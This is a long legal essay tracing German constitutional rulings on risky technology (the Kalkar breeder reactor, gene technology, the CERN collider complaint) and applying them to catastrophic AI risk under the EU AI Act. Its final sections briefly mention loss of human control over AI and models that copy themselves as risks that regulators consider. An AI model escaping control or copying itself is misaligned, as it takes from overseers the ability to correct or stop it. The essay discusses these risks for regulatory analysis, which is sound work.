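After thirteen months it had agreed on criteria for judging energy systems and on a description of the options for the next fifty years. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's later summary, the majority wanted the country to be able to decide in about 1990 whether to use nuclear power long term. Until then, governments should promote energy saving and renewable sources as strongly as possible while keeping nuclear power available. This advice put the duty to re-examine into practice by setting a date for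 the decision and offering a real alternative.

The commission did not settle the breeder question before the 1980 election. It accepted building the prototype as research, demanded that it be at least as safe as a modern water-cooled reactor, and asked for two studies. The next Bundestag revived the commission in May 1981 under a new chairman, Harald Schäfer of the SPD.

For the first study, scientists at the Karlsruhe research centre reviewed the literature on Bethe-Tait accidents to find out whether the burst of energy could exceed the 370 megawatt-seconds that engineers had designed the vessel to withstand. They estimated less than 100 even on pessimistic assumptions and considered a burst above the design limit "practically excluded", the court's own phrase. The centre had developed the reactor, so its scientists were judging their own work. But Hans Bethe, one of the physicists the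 accident is named after, wrote to the commission in March 1982 that his 1956 paper had been "far too conservative" and that he had great confidence in the Karlsruhe group's conclusions.

The second study, led by the Society for Reactor Safety (GRS), a technical expert organisation, compared Kalkar with the water-cooled reactor Biblis B. The GRS engineers calculated that even the worst accident at Kalkar would cause no early deaths from radiation sickness, whereas the German Risk Study of 1979 had given a maximum of 14,500 for a water-cooled reactor. They also expected far fewer later deaths. Some of this difference must come from size, since Biblis B produced about four times as much power. The engineers had no operating data on the probability of a burst above the design limit, so they used estimates from 15 experts and institutions from several countries.

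A parallel group of critics, led by the Munich physicist Benecke, also expected fewer early deaths than at a water-cooled reactor, but more late ones and a much larger contaminated area. They assumed that the containment would fail at once and that half of the less volatile radioactive material would escape. They gave no probabilities, so nobody could calculate a risk from their figures. Marth calls their assumptions extremely pessimistic and says that correcting them brings the two studies nearly into agreement. If so, the groups disagreed mainly about how the building would behave in an accident that nobody had ever observed, and neither could prove the other wrong.

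The critics did not deliver their part until September 1982, the month the commission had to vote. The two groups never wrote the joint report the commission had planned.

### Lifting the condition

On 23 September 1982 the commission voted 11 to 5 to recommend that parliament lift its condition. The majority concluded that the risk of the Kalkar reactor was in the same range as that of the water-cooled reactors already running, and that starting it was politically responsible. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Zwischenbericht und Empfehlungen der Enquete-Kommission „Zukünftige Kernenergie-Politik“* (1982) gives both the majority's and the minority's recommendations.

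The FDP ministers had left the government six days before this vote. On 1 October the Bundestag elected the Christian Democrat Helmut Kohl as chancellor, with FDP votes. On 3 December 1982 a majority adopted the research committee's recommendation, which removed the political obstacle to starting the reactor, according to the Deutscher Bundestag. Marth reports that most SPD members voted against it and that those who had always supported the breeder stayed away.

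The change of government apparently changed more votes than the risk studies did. The SPD had governed for most of the reactor's construction and had helped write the condition as a compromise that kept the project going. Its research minister, Andreas von Bülow, was still defending funding for the reactor in July 1982, but a few months later, in opposition, he wanted to mothball it.

Parliament kept its promise to vote again before start-up, but it voted when the reactor was still years from completion, so it knew little more about how the plant would work in practice than it had in 1978. When the Chernobyl accident gave it a strong reason to reconsider, no further vote on Kalkar was due.

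### A finished reactor without a licence

The new government had to find more money, because the estimated construction cost had reached 6.5 billion marks and the partners had secured only 3.7 billion. Heinz Riesenhuber, the new research minister, persuaded the electricity companies and manufacturers to pay much more, which cut his ministry's share from 59 to under 49 percent. The number of workers on the site rose from about 800 in 1982 to 3,300 a year later. In May 1985 engineers finished filling the reactor vessel and the primary loops with sodium, which under the contracts completed the construction.

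Maas had meanwhile lost again in April 1984, when the administrative court in Düsseldorf dismissed his claims against all permits issued up to 1982. The judges held that he could not demand a complete physical model of a Bethe-Tait accident without estimates, because this would mean "misjudging" the limits of human knowledge. They had taken the phrase from the Kalkar ruling.

The operator still needed two permits from North Rhine-Westphalia, one to load the fuel and one to run the reactor. The SPD won an absolute majority in the state in May 1985. Friedhelm Farthmann had issued about a dozen of the reactor's partial permits as a minister and now led the SPD in the state parliament. He spoke of a "hellfire" that nobody should light and said the state would, if necessary, litigate until the project quietly died.

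Reimut Jochimsen, the state's economy minister, took over the licensing. With each partial permit, the authority had to find provisionally that the whole plant would meet the legal conditions. Jochimsen's ministry last made this finding in October 1985, in a permit for minor construction work. In mid-1986, a few months after Chernobyl, he announced at a press conference that he could no longer make it. He cited similarities with the Chernobyl reactor, doubts about the Bethe-Tait calculations and technical faults at the plant. In spring 1987 he announced that he intended to reject the application to load the fuel.

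In November 1984 about 200 kilograms of sodium particles caught fire on the roof of the reactor building. In August 1985 workers found leaks in tanks meant to collect drained sodium, and in January 1986 a measuring probe broke off inside the reactor vessel. Engineers repaired the damage or changed the design in each case. Two critics had used an American computer program to calculate much larger bursts in a Bethe-Tait accident, but Karlsruhe scientists attributed the critics' results to modelling errors.

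Most official experts disagreed with the minister. The head of the inspection association for the Rhineland wrote in August 1986 that there was no safety reason not to start the reactor and that the decision was now political. In April 1987 the Reactor Safety Commission compared Kalkar with Chernobyl and ruled out an accident that would destroy every barrier, as the one at Chernobyl had.

Marth believes the state was simply obstructing the reactor. He ran part of the project, so he is not a neutral witness, but Farthmann's remarks support him. The state's best defence is that Chernobyl happened between the positive finding and the negative one. An authority that must apply the latest knowledge could hardly ignore the worst reactor accident in history, but it did not need years to decide whether a sodium-cooled reactor could fail in the same way.

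### The instruction of 1988

The states license nuclear plants on behalf of the federation, so the federal government can give them orders under Article 85(3) of the Basic Law. On 27 April 1988 Klaus Töpfer, the federal environment minister, instructed North Rhine-Westphalia to follow his legal views on the provisional finding and on how far earlier permits bound the licensing authority. He also told the state to accept the Reactor Safety Commission's assessment of Chernobyl and to order no more reports on it. He did not instruct the state to grant the permit.

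The state government sued, claiming that the instruction violated its rights as a state within the federation. The Constitutional Court dismissed the action on 22 May 1990 (BVerfGE 81, 310). It held that the state always keeps the power to act towards applicants and neighbours, but has the power to decide the substance of a case only until the federation takes it over. The federation may do so at any time after hearing the state. The state must then obey even if it considers the instruction unlawful, unless the federation demands something utterly irresponsible.

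This was a complete legal victory for the federal government, but it changed almost nothing. State officials still handled every document, chose most of the experts, and could follow every answer with new questions. In Marth's account, they reopened matters that earlier permits had settled and replaced experienced assessors with newcomers who needed a year to learn the subject. The weekly *Die Zeit* coined the verb "kalkarisieren" for this. Horst Sendler, a former president of the Federal Administrative Court, described the general method as applying a statute in a way that makes it unusable.

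Töpfer could have issued more instructions, and the operator could have sued the state for its inaction. Marth criticizes the federal ministry for not assembling a technical team to supervise the state's work. But he concedes that a government cannot run a licensing procedure by constantly issuing instructions, and that a lawsuit would have taken another two or three years.

### What stopped the reactor

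The finished breeder cost money even while idle because its sodium had to be kept hot and circulating. Engineers feared that draining the sodium or letting it solidify would damage the plant. From 1988 the research ministry, the electricity companies and Siemens shared the cost of 105 million marks a year, under an agreement that ran until the end of 1991. At a meeting on 20 March 1991, they decided to pay no more because they no longer expected the state to grant the licence. Adding several years of these costs to the 6.5 billion marks budgeted for construction is consistent with the usually cited total of about 7 billion.

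The Kalkar ruling removed the legal doubt about the project, and the Bundestag voted for construction in 1978 and cleared the way for operation in 1982, so neither stopped the reactor. The research ministry and the companies publicly blamed North Rhine-Westphalia. They were largely right, because the reactor could not run without a licence from the state, however much its owners spent, and they had kept paying for as long as they hoped to get one.

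Cost determined when the project ended and probably made it easier to abandon. In 1988 the head of the electricity company Badenwerk refused to contribute to the waiting costs and denied that the reactor had any research value, although he was also president of the German nuclear industry's association. The federal government needed money for reunification, and even members of the governing parties might have refused further payments. If the breeder had still been expected to provide cheap fuel while uranium was scarce, its backers might have waited longer or pushed Töpfer harder. But they had already paid for nearly all of the plant, so cost alone would have been a strange reason to give up just before switching it on.

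The Münster judges had feared that officials could use the open wording of section 7 to introduce breeders without parliament. Officials instead used it to block a breeder that parliament had approved. Supporters of the open wording had expected it to make reactors safer as knowledge grew. But it also lets an authority delay a reactor for years without proving it unsafe, because an authority that must apply the newest knowledge can always ask for another report, and courts give it wide discretion in judging the answers.

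### The plutonium application

Opponents of plutonium also asked the Constitutional Court to do what the Bundestag would not. A state government or a third of the Bundestag's members could ask the court to review a statute without a lawsuit. Hesse's government filed such an application on 20 March 1987, shortly before it lost office. The SPD's parliamentary group filed a largely similar one on 21 April 1988, six days before Töpfer's instruction. The group asked the court to declare parts of the Atomic Energy Act incompatible with the right to life and physical integrity to the extent that they allowed the deliberate production, reprocessing, transport or other use of plutonium for energy.

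The applicants argued that circumstances had changed in the way the Kalkar judges had described. They said the expectations behind the Act's fourth amendment, of 1976, had proved "fundamentally wrong", because the country needed plutonium neither for its energy supply nor to dispose of spent fuel, and using it cost far more than using uranium. In their view, accepting the remaining danger to present and future generations therefore no longer served any public interest.

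Wagner replied that ordinary reactors cannot avoid producing plutonium, and that splitting it supplies 30 to 40 percent of their energy. West German plants produced about 4.5 tonnes a year, with or without reprocessing. Like Marburger, he relied on the Basic Law's list of federal powers, and he argued that parliament, not the court, must decide what to do if circumstances change.

His technical point is correct but does not address part of the application, which challenged the deliberate production and separation of plutonium rather than its unavoidable appearance in spent fuel. His point about parliament is stronger. Even if the old expectations had failed completely, Kalkar would have required parliament to examine its decision rather than requiring the court to ban the material.

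Neither application led to a ban. The Act continued to permit the use of plutonium, and parliament itself later ended reprocessing for German power stations when it decided to give up nuclear energy.

### Leaving nuclear power

The SPD and the Greens won the 1998 federal election and negotiated an exit from nuclear power with the electricity companies. Blätter's *Vereinbarung zwischen der Bundesregierung und den Energieversorgungsunternehmen vom 14. Juni 2000* (2000) reproduces the agreement, in which the companies kept their own opinion of nuclear power but respected the government's decision to end it. Both sides signed it in June 2001.

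The bill that followed, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur geordneten Beendigung der Kernenergienutzung* (2001), expressly abandoned the 1959 decision and relied on Kalkar for parliament's right to do so. It described German reactors as highly safe by international standards and did not claim that they had become more dangerous. But it noted that nobody could completely rule out an accident with a large release of radiation, and it sought to limit how long people would have to bear this risk.

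The Bundestag passed the law on 14 December 2001, and it took effect in April 2002. It banned new nuclear power stations and capped how much more electricity each existing one could produce. From July 2005, operators could no longer send spent fuel for reprocessing. Parliament took the basic decision by statute, as Kalkar demands, but it had limited influence on the contents. The government had already settled the main points with the companies, and the draft law listed no alternatives.

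In late 2010, a new majority of Christian Democrats and Free Democrats extended the reactors' lives by an average of twelve years. In March 2011, a tsunami destroyed the Fukushima plant in Japan. By that summer, the same majority and most of the opposition had passed a law reversing the extension. It immediately ended eight reactors' right to operate and set closing dates for the other nine, the last at the end of 2022. Parliament later allowed the final three to run until 15 April 2023 because of the energy crisis.

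Three energy companies complained to the Constitutional Court. They argued that the Fukushima accident had revealed nothing new about German reactors, which do not face tsunamis of that kind. On 6 December 2016, the court ruled that parliament could speed up the nuclear exit because of the accident, even without new findings of danger. Parliament may reassess how much residual risk people should accept and may take the public's changed attitude into account.

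The court requires parliament to re-examine its decision only if unforeseen developments undermine it, but lets parliament change its mind even when the facts stay the same. This is consistent with Kalkar, because if accepting a risk is a political decision, so is withdrawing that acceptance. The freedom to reconsider also answers part of the complaint that citizens had no choice about the burden, though only for those who can win a majority.

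But parliament cannot pass the whole cost of changing its mind on to companies that had relied on its earlier laws. The court found that two of them would lose a substantial part of their 2002 electricity allowances, and that the law offered no compensation for investments made while the 2010 extension was in force. In 2021 the government agreed to pay the companies about 2.4 billion euros.

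## How the rules fared with gene technology and a particle collider

From 1959, nobody in West Germany could build a reactor without a licence under the Atomic Energy Act. The Kalkar judges therefore never had to consider a dangerous technology on which parliament had made no decision. That situation arose in the 1980s with gene technology, which companies were ready to use before the Bundestag had passed a law on it.

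### An insulin plant in Frankfurt

Gene technologists take a gene from one organism and put it into another, which then makes the protein that the gene encodes. The chemical company Hoechst wanted to use this method to make human insulin for people with diabetes. According to The Scientist's *Biotech Plant Draws Fire in Germany*, the 40-million-dollar project in Frankfurt had three stages: producing the biomass, extracting proinsulin, the precursor of insulin, and turning it into insulin. Environmental groups opposed the plant, and the state administration approved the second stage but soon reversed its decision. Hoechst's chairman called the setback "terrifying" and "ridiculous".

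The federal government issued safety guidelines for gene technology in 1978, modelled on American ones. They sorted experiments into four risk classes and required stricter precautions in each higher class. But they bound only state institutions and publicly funded projects, and private companies followed them voluntarily. The government considered a statute that would bind everyone but dropped the idea in 1981. From 1988, companies that used gene technology in production needed a permit under the clean-air statute, which also covers ordinary factories.

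The licensing authority required safety level LP2 for the Hoechst plant, although the expert commission on biological safety thought the lower level, LP1, was enough. The commission feared that authorities would make the stricter level a general condition for permits, according to a paper printed by the Deutscher Bundestag. The paper also criticized the commission for behaving like the highest authority on biological safety when nobody had defined its powers in licensing.

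### The Kassel ruling

Neighbours challenged the permits, and on 6 November 1989 the Hessian Higher Administrative Court in Kassel temporarily stopped the project in summary proceedings. The judges held that nobody could build or run such plants "as long as the Parliament does not specifically allow the use of gene technology" (translation from the Los Angeles Times' *W. German Gene Plant Blocked*).

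The Kassel judges combined the state's duty to protect life and health with the statutory reservation and concluded that parliament itself had to decide whether to allow gene technology in such plants. They found no such decision in the clean-air statute or any other law, so the authority had no basis for a permit and Hoechst could not build.

The Kassel judges had some support in Kalkar for requiring a decision by parliament. The Constitutional Court had found parliament's decision on breeder reactors in the text and history of the Atomic Energy Act, and a similar decision on modified organisms is hard to find in a general statute about industrial plants. But the Atomic Energy Act itself prohibited unlicensed reactors, whereas the Kassel judges derived a prohibition from the constitution because parliament had not passed one.

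The ruling formally bound only the parties to the case, but companies and scientists feared that it would stop all work with gene technology, in both research and production.

### Whether private technology needs permission

Lawyers criticised the ruling fiercely. In a free society, people may do whatever the law does not forbid, and the state has to justify any prohibition. The Tübingen lawyers Wolfgang Graf Vitzthum and Tatjana Geddert-Steinacher thought the Kassel judges had reversed this principle by making Hoechst wait for permission. *Biologische Sicherheit bei der Nutzung der Gentechnik* (Gloede, Bechmann and colleagues, 1993), a study for the Bundestag's technology assessment office, describes this as the centre of the dispute.

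The statutory reservation makes the objection stronger. Companies have a right to carry on their business and scientists have a right to do research. A ban on gene technology restricts both rights, so it too needs a statute. The Kassel judges had no statute for their ban, yet they justified it with a rule that forbids the state to interfere with rights without one.

The duty to protect does not solve this problem, because it obliges the state to respond to a danger but lets parliament choose between licences, inspections, liability and a ban. Judges who derive a general ban directly from the duty make that choice for parliament. The Constitutional Court finds a breach of the duty only if the state has done nothing or its measures are plainly inadequate. In an answer to the Bundestag in March 1990, the federal government could point to its guidelines, rules in clean-air and water law, and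 accident-prevention rules for industry.

Vitzthum and Geddert-Steinacher (1990), in *Der Zweck im Gentechnikrecht*, also argued that a technology is not harmful to the public from the outset just because it may carry risks. They thought the state should promote each technology's opportunities as well as limit its dangers. They later proposed weighing the operators' rights against those of the people affected.

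The Bremen law professor Winter and his colleagues defended the ruling for the radicalism that its critics disliked. In their view, the judges had made clear that society must now decide together whether to release a new technology, rather than simply accepting technical progress as something outside the law, and that parliament is responsible for that decision.

The two sides disagree mainly about what should happen while parliament does nothing. The Kassel rule keeps the technology out until its supporters find a majority in the Bundestag, while the critics' rule lets it in unless its opponents find one. Winter's position is attractive if the harm could be irreversible, because a statute passed afterwards would come too late. But the insulin plant was a poor case for it, since the officials and the experts had disagreed only about whether to apply LP1 or the next level up.

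Gloede and colleagues criticised the ruling for distinguishing too little between technologies that pose different degrees of danger. If every new technology had to wait for a vote, parliament would hold up many harmless inventions. A narrower rule, covering only technologies that could do irreversible harm on a large scale, would avoid this problem, but judges would still be imposing a ban that parliament had not passed.

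By 1993, Gloede and colleagues found that neither the courts nor legal scholars had followed the Kassel ruling in its strict form. Among the German decisions discussed here, it is the only one that bars private technology until parliament allows it. Anyone who argues that companies need parliament's permission to develop an unlicensed technology, such as advanced AI, therefore has to rely on Kassel, a much weaker authority than Kalkar.

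### The Genetic Engineering Act of 1990

The Bundestag ended the uncertainty within eight months. The government had already adopted a bill in July 1989 because gene technology was growing in importance and European directives were coming. The government thought the existing law was sufficient, but after the Kassel ruling nearly everyone in the Bundestag agreed that a statute was urgent.

The bill's contents were disputed. Committees of the Bundesrat had proposed 253 changes, a record for that chamber. The Greens wanted to stop all gene technology for five years and close the existing laboratories and plants. On 29 March 1990 the governing coalition passed the bill in a roll-call vote against the opposition's proposals, and the Genetic Engineering Act took effect on 1 July.

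Gloede and colleagues remark that parliament had rarely passed such a long and disputed law so fast. The ruling had produced the public decision that Winter wanted, but under pressure that left less time to consider it. The haste did less damage than it might have, because a Bundestag commission of inquiry had studied gene technology from 1984 to 1987 and made almost 200 recommendations, including binding safety rules.

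Germany's Gene Technology Act uses the kind of open-ended wording that the Kalkar judges had approved. Operators must assess the risks and take the precautions that the state of science and technology requires. The Act assigns work in closed facilities to four safety levels, ranging from no expected risk to a high risk or a reasonable suspicion of one. Under the 1990 rules, a research laboratory at the lowest level only had to notify the authority, while a production plant needed a permit at any level. Applicants who meet the Act's conditions are entitled to a permit, whereas a nuclear authority may refuse one even if the applicant meets the conditions.

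Anyone who wanted to release modified organisms into the environment needed a permit from the Federal Health Office, which had to judge whether the possible harm was acceptable in relation to the purpose of the release. The government set the detailed safety measures by ordinance. Shortly before the vote, lawmakers gave the Bundestag a say in two of these ordinances, including the main one on safety, so parliament kept some influence over rules that the Kalkar judges had been content to leave to the executive.

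The Act also regulated the expert commission. Ten of its fifteen members had to be scientific experts, and the other five came from groups such as trade unions and environmental organisations. This partly met Benda's demand that parliament regulate such committees, though he had opposed seats for interest groups.

The lawmakers did more on compensation than the Kalkar judges had required. They made operators liable, up to 160 million marks, for harm caused by a genetic modification even if the operator had done nothing wrong. People harmed by a risk that an authority has accepted can claim money from the company that created it. This addresses Beck's complaint about uninsured hazards only up to that limit, and the Act provides no compensation for general ecological damage.

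The Act's stated purposes are to protect people and the environment and to create a legal framework for research and for the use and promotion of gene technology. Environmental groups wanted promotion removed from this list. They argued that nobody had thought of using traffic law to promote the car industry. The legal scholar Lukes predicted that protection would take priority anyway, as it does under the Atomic Energy Act, and according to Gloede and colleagues he was right.

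### A particular duty of care

Twenty years later, the government of Saxony-Anhalt complained that parliament had become too cautious. It challenged amendments from 2004 and 2008 that mainly concerned genetically modified crops. Farmers had to report such crops to a federal register at least three months before sowing, and anyone could look up the plant and the plot online, though not the farmer's name. Farmers could also be liable if pollen from their crops reached a neighbour's field and reduced the value of the harvest. The state government thought that the register would help opponents find and destroy the fields, and that the liability rules violated farmers' property rights and occupational freedom.

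The Federal Constitutional Court (2010) upheld all the challenged provisions on 24 November 2010. Scientists could not yet conclusively assess the long-term consequences of genetic engineering, and modified organisms might spread irreversibly once released. The judges held that this uncertainty gives the legislature a "particular duty of care". They also relied on Article 20a of the Basic Law, which obliges the state to protect natural resources, partly out of responsibility for future generations. That article dates from 1994, after the Kalkar ruling.

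In this case the duty of care helped to justify what parliament had already done, and the judges ordered no further precautions. Uncertainty gave parliament room to restrict a technology, just as it had given parliament room to permit one in Kalkar. The duty would matter more if parliament had done almost nothing about a hazard with unknown long-term effects. Even then it would concern what parliament must do, and would not by itself stop companies from going ahead in the meantime, which the Kassel judges had forbidden.

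### The complaint about CERN

Everybody in the nuclear cases agreed that the hazard existed, but in 2008 a German woman living in Zurich asked the courts to protect her from one that most of the scientists concerned considered impossible. She objected to the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Physicists there collide two beams of protons travelling in opposite directions through a ring-shaped tunnel 27 kilometres long. They had begun with an energy of about 2 trillion electronvolts and planned to reach 14 trillion.

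According to one theory of gravity, such collisions could create miniature black holes. The woman feared that one might pull in the matter around it, grow and destroy the Earth, in the worst case within five years. CERN is immune from its member states' courts, so she sued Germany, one of the twenty members. She wanted the government to use its influence in CERN's council to keep the energy at the level of older accelerators until somebody had refuted the warnings empirically. The administrative court in Cologne refused to issue an urgent order, and so did the Higher Administrative Court in Münster, which had earlier referred the Kalkar case to the Federal Constitutional Court.

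On 18 February 2010 a chamber of the Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010) declined to hear her complaint (2 BvR 2502/08). The chamber took the view that Kalkar and Mülheim-Kärlich had settled the constitutional rules, but it still had to explain how they apply when the feared harm is the end of the world.

The chamber set strict rules. It kept Kalkar's sliding scale, under which a more serious harm must be less likely. If a scientific project might lead to an event of "apocalyptic" proportions, that event must be practically ruled out according to current science and technology. If there is a comprehensible way for a catastrophe to happen that scientists are discussing or that experts cannot completely rule out, the state must take suitable precautions and must not itself take part in the dangerous activity.

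This standard is more demanding than the wording of Kalkar, because it creates a duty whenever experts cannot fully exclude a possibility. Residual risk covers only hypothetical chains of events that lie beyond such reasonable doubt.

### What the complainant had to show

The woman's case failed before the judges had to apply these rules to a real danger. She first had to show that a danger existed, and then that the state had taken no protective measures or only obviously useless ones. For both, the judges required a *schlüssig* account, which in German procedure means that the claim would follow if the alleged facts were true.

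*German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), a news report on the case, quotes the court as finding her "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about". She only had to explain coherently how the collider might destroy the Earth, not prove that it would, so the headline overstates her task.

The judges said that anyone who warns of a disaster must address the arguments against it at an adequate technical level, especially in an advanced science such as physics. The warning must not depend on assumptions that contradict the field's established knowledge, and others must be able to test the supposed chain of events independently. The woman relied on ideas about an "atto-quasar" and "superfluidity" that, by her own account, nobody had published or worked out even in outline.

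She also could not make up for these gaps by demanding that the state prove her wrong. The judges thought that otherwise anyone could stop any research project by inventing a warning about it. This limit is sensible, because people can invent warnings much faster than physicists can refute them.

### Whether the size of the harm lowers the burden

The judges held that the complainant in the collider case had to explain coherently how the Earth might be destroyed. A larger possible disaster lowers the probability at which the state must act, but it does not remove the need for such an explanation.

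The sliding scale would be unworkable if a complainant could allege any damage without giving a reason to think it possible, because she could then defeat any safety assessment by imagining a larger disaster.

The judges distinguished the nuclear cases on this point. Reactors undoubtedly contain lethal radioactivity, and the only question was whether engineers could control it. With the collider, the woman and the government disagreed about whether there was any danger to control. A complainant who fears a new hazard must therefore establish that it exists before challenging the precautions, which isn't necessary when the hazard is undisputed.

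This may be hard on people who recognise a new danger before anyone has studied it properly. The judges partly allowed for this. They said the state has a greater responsibility when it enters scientifically unknown territory, and must gather as much information as possible and analyse the risk. But a private person who wants a court to enforce these duties must still present a coherent warning.

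### The weight of scientific consensus

The physicists had several reasons for thinking the collider was safe. They doubted that it would produce black holes. According to a theorem by Stephen Hawking, any that did appear would evaporate at once. Even if Hawking was wrong, cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere without harming the Earth. And if miniature black holes could destroy celestial bodies, the dense stars known as white dwarfs and neutron stars could not exist.

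The Bundesverfassungsgericht allowed the government to rely on this majority view. As in Wyhl, it left the choice between defensible scientific opinions to the executive. The judges noted that even the scientists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had refuted their models. Most scientists ruled out the assumptions behind those models and considered the scenarios refuted.

A court therefore treats even an apocalyptic harm as residual risk if scientists consider it ruled out and the complainant's only objection is that they might be wrong. The judges accepted, as in Kalkar, that scientists might be wrong, but this is true of all science, so it gives no reason to stop one experiment rather than another.

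This reasoning is less reassuring when everything is at stake, because the chance that a safety argument contains a mistake may be much greater than the probability it assigns to the disaster. If the safety of the Earth depended on a single argument with a one-in-a-hundred chance of a hidden flaw, the remaining doubt would be far too large to ignore. With three independent arguments of the same quality, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a million. The physicists' arguments overlap somewhat, so this calculation can't give an exact figure for them. But the evidence from cosmic rays does not depend on Hawking's theorem, and that independence is a much better reason for reassurance than the number of physicists who agree.

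The judges did not examine the consensus in this way. They also ruled inadmissible the woman's complaint that the government had adopted the majority's assessment without checking it. The people best able to judge a collider's risks are particle physicists, many of whom want its results. That interest does not make them wrong, and their arguments here were strong, but it is a reason for the government to have somebody independent check those arguments. The judges could have required such a check without deciding any question of physics.

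The judges left open whether Germany must protect people from a danger created by an international organisation to which it belongs. If it has no such duty, even a person with a well-founded warning about CERN could not use the German courts to make Germany act. She could not sue CERN in those courts either, because it has immunity.

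## Who has authorised catastrophic AI risk

CERN belongs to states, whose governments vote in its council, but private companies build most frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). In Europe and the United States, they need no licence to train one. *Extreme risks from AI*, by the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an organisation of national parliaments, lists four concerns from independent expert assessments: cyberattacks that might reach nuclear command systems, help for non-experts who want biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and the loss of human control.

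Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control. The rules in the Kalkar ruling apply to it only by analogy.

### Whether the choice is essential

The Constitutional Court looks first at how strongly a decision affects basic rights. An AI model that helped somebody start a pandemic would threaten the lives of everyone in the country. The harm from AI could outlast that of any reactor accident. If people permanently lost control of AI, no later parliament could reconsider the decision that led to it, and it is hard to think of a bigger change to the structure of the state.

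The Kalkar judges also cited the controls that nuclear power requires, and frontier models may need similar ones. To prevent the theft of a dangerous model, a state might have to guard data centres, vet their staff and record who buys advanced chips. The Münster judges feared this kind of surveillance in a plutonium economy.

The probability of a catastrophe matters more for whether anybody may accept the risk than for who should decide. Perhaps nobody knows whether AI could cause one, whereas everybody knew that plutonium was poisonous. However, much of what the Münster judges feared was also a prediction. The doctrine would be unworkable if any imagined disaster made a decision essential, but the European Union's legislature took the AI hazard seriously enough to write rules for it.

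The decision parliament would have to make is less clear for AI than for nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Act covers nuclear fuel and names the isotopes. AI includes spam filters and chess programs, which parliament can safely ignore, and no physical property separates them from a dangerous model. Lawmakers therefore have to use an indirect measure, such as the amount of computation used in training, and a training method that needs less computation can make that measure obsolete. The choice to allow systems that might cause a catastrophe is essential by nearly every criterion, but parliament cannot make it without also deciding which systems it covers.

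### No licence, no act of state

A German court could hardly act on this conclusion. The essentiality doctrine divides decisions between parliament and the executive, so it applies when the state does something that may need a statute. At Kalkar, two ministers had issued a permit, but when a company in San Francisco trains a model, no German official has acted, and the company may do whatever the law does not forbid. Only the Kassel judges thought that a private technology could not be used until parliament had authorised it.

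The state does play a limited part. A town may grant a building permit for a data centre, but its officials check things like noise and fire safety, not which models will run there. Governments also buy supercomputers with money that parliaments approve, much as the Bundestag funded breeder research. The doctrine applies most directly when a state uses a frontier model itself, for example to decide which travellers the police should search. An army might have more freedom, given the missile ruling.

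In Mülheim-Kärlich, the court found that the state shared responsibility for a reactor because it had licensed it. Even where it has issued no licence, the state has a duty to protect people from private companies, but the court lets the legislature choose the means and intervenes only if these are plainly inadequate. Once the legislature regulates, however, the essentiality doctrine applies to its law, as it did in the climate case. The main law on AI in Germany comes from the European Union.

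### What the AI Act allows

The European Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the member states' governments approved it in May. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk and lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images. None of these practices involves helping with biological weapons or the loss of human control.

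The tier below the prohibitions covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or assists surgeons. Article 9 requires the company to identify the foreseeable risks, reduce them as far as is technically feasible, and make sure that the residual risk, a term familiar from Kalkar, "is judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who judges this or by what standard. In practice the company usually does, because most providers of high-risk systems check their own compliance.

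Article 9 also covers only risks that a company can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing technical information. The company's assessment therefore leaves out any risk that nobody can reasonably reduce. Under Kalkar, by contrast, a reactor got no licence if engineers could not yet provide a necessary precaution.

Frontier models fall under a separate chapter on general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which comes from very advanced capabilities and can spread widely through the products that use the model. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the company must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. Article 55 requires the company to test the model, partly by trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and mitigate the systemic risks. The company must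 also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The article sets no limit on the risk that may remain.

The company does not need approval before it releases the model, whereas a reactor operator had to satisfy the authority before construction. The Commission can investigate after release, require more safeguards and take the model off the market, and since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines. But it has to find the fault in a model that may already have millions of users.

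Some of the dangers could also arise before a model is released. The amended AI Act's rules on general-purpose models apply to companies that place such models on the EU market, wherever the companies are based (marked-up text in Osborne Clarke, 2026). A company that keeps a model for its own research may therefore fall outside them. The Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, required a licence to build a reactor.

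It is debatable whether the EU legislature has authorised catastrophic AI risk by passing these rules. The Kalkar judges might well have thought so. They inferred parliament's decision on breeders partly from the official reasons for the 1959 bill, and held that a parliament that permits an activity and sets its conditions is responsible for the remaining risk. The EU legislature likewise gave its reasons in the AI Act's introductory paragraphs, or recitals, which mention biological and nuclear risks, models that copy themselves, and the difficulty of keeping models aligned with human intent.

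But the same recitals describe a chain reaction that might affect up to "an entire city", far less than the catastrophe some experts fear. The Atomic Energy Act banned reactors unless the operator had taken every necessary precaution, while the AI Act regulates models that companies were already free to build. Members could vote for the AI Act because they preferred some rules to none, without approving of the risk. The 2024 vote is better evidence that lawmakers knew about the danger than that they accepted it.

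### Developers set their own limits

Article 55 does not specify how much risk is too much, so companies mostly decide this themselves under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts wrote the code with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

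Under that chapter, a company examines at least four systemic risks, which largely match the IPU's list. For each risk, it normally defines measurable levels of danger, based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one level that its model has not reached. It explains how it will use these levels to decide whether the risk is acceptable, then tests the model, allows a safety margin and decides. It may keep developing or selling the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, receives the company's plan and a report on each model.

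For biological weapons, one company might set its critical level at a model that enables a biology student to produce a known virus. A competitor might set its level at a model that helps an experienced team design a new virus, and could then release much more capable systems without extra safeguards. Both levels are measurable, and both companies can give reasons for their choice. The AI Office may find one company's reasons inadequate, but the Act sets no acceptable level of risk to judge them against.

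Letting companies set their own limits has some advantages. Nobody has found a reliable measure of catastrophic risk, and the companies know their models best. Writing the limits down in advance also makes it more embarrassing for a company to move them when a profitable model exceeds them. Nuclear engineers likewise began by choosing for themselves which accident a plant had to withstand. But at Kalkar, the authority and its experts then demanded a stronger vessel and a core catcher, and the company had to build them.

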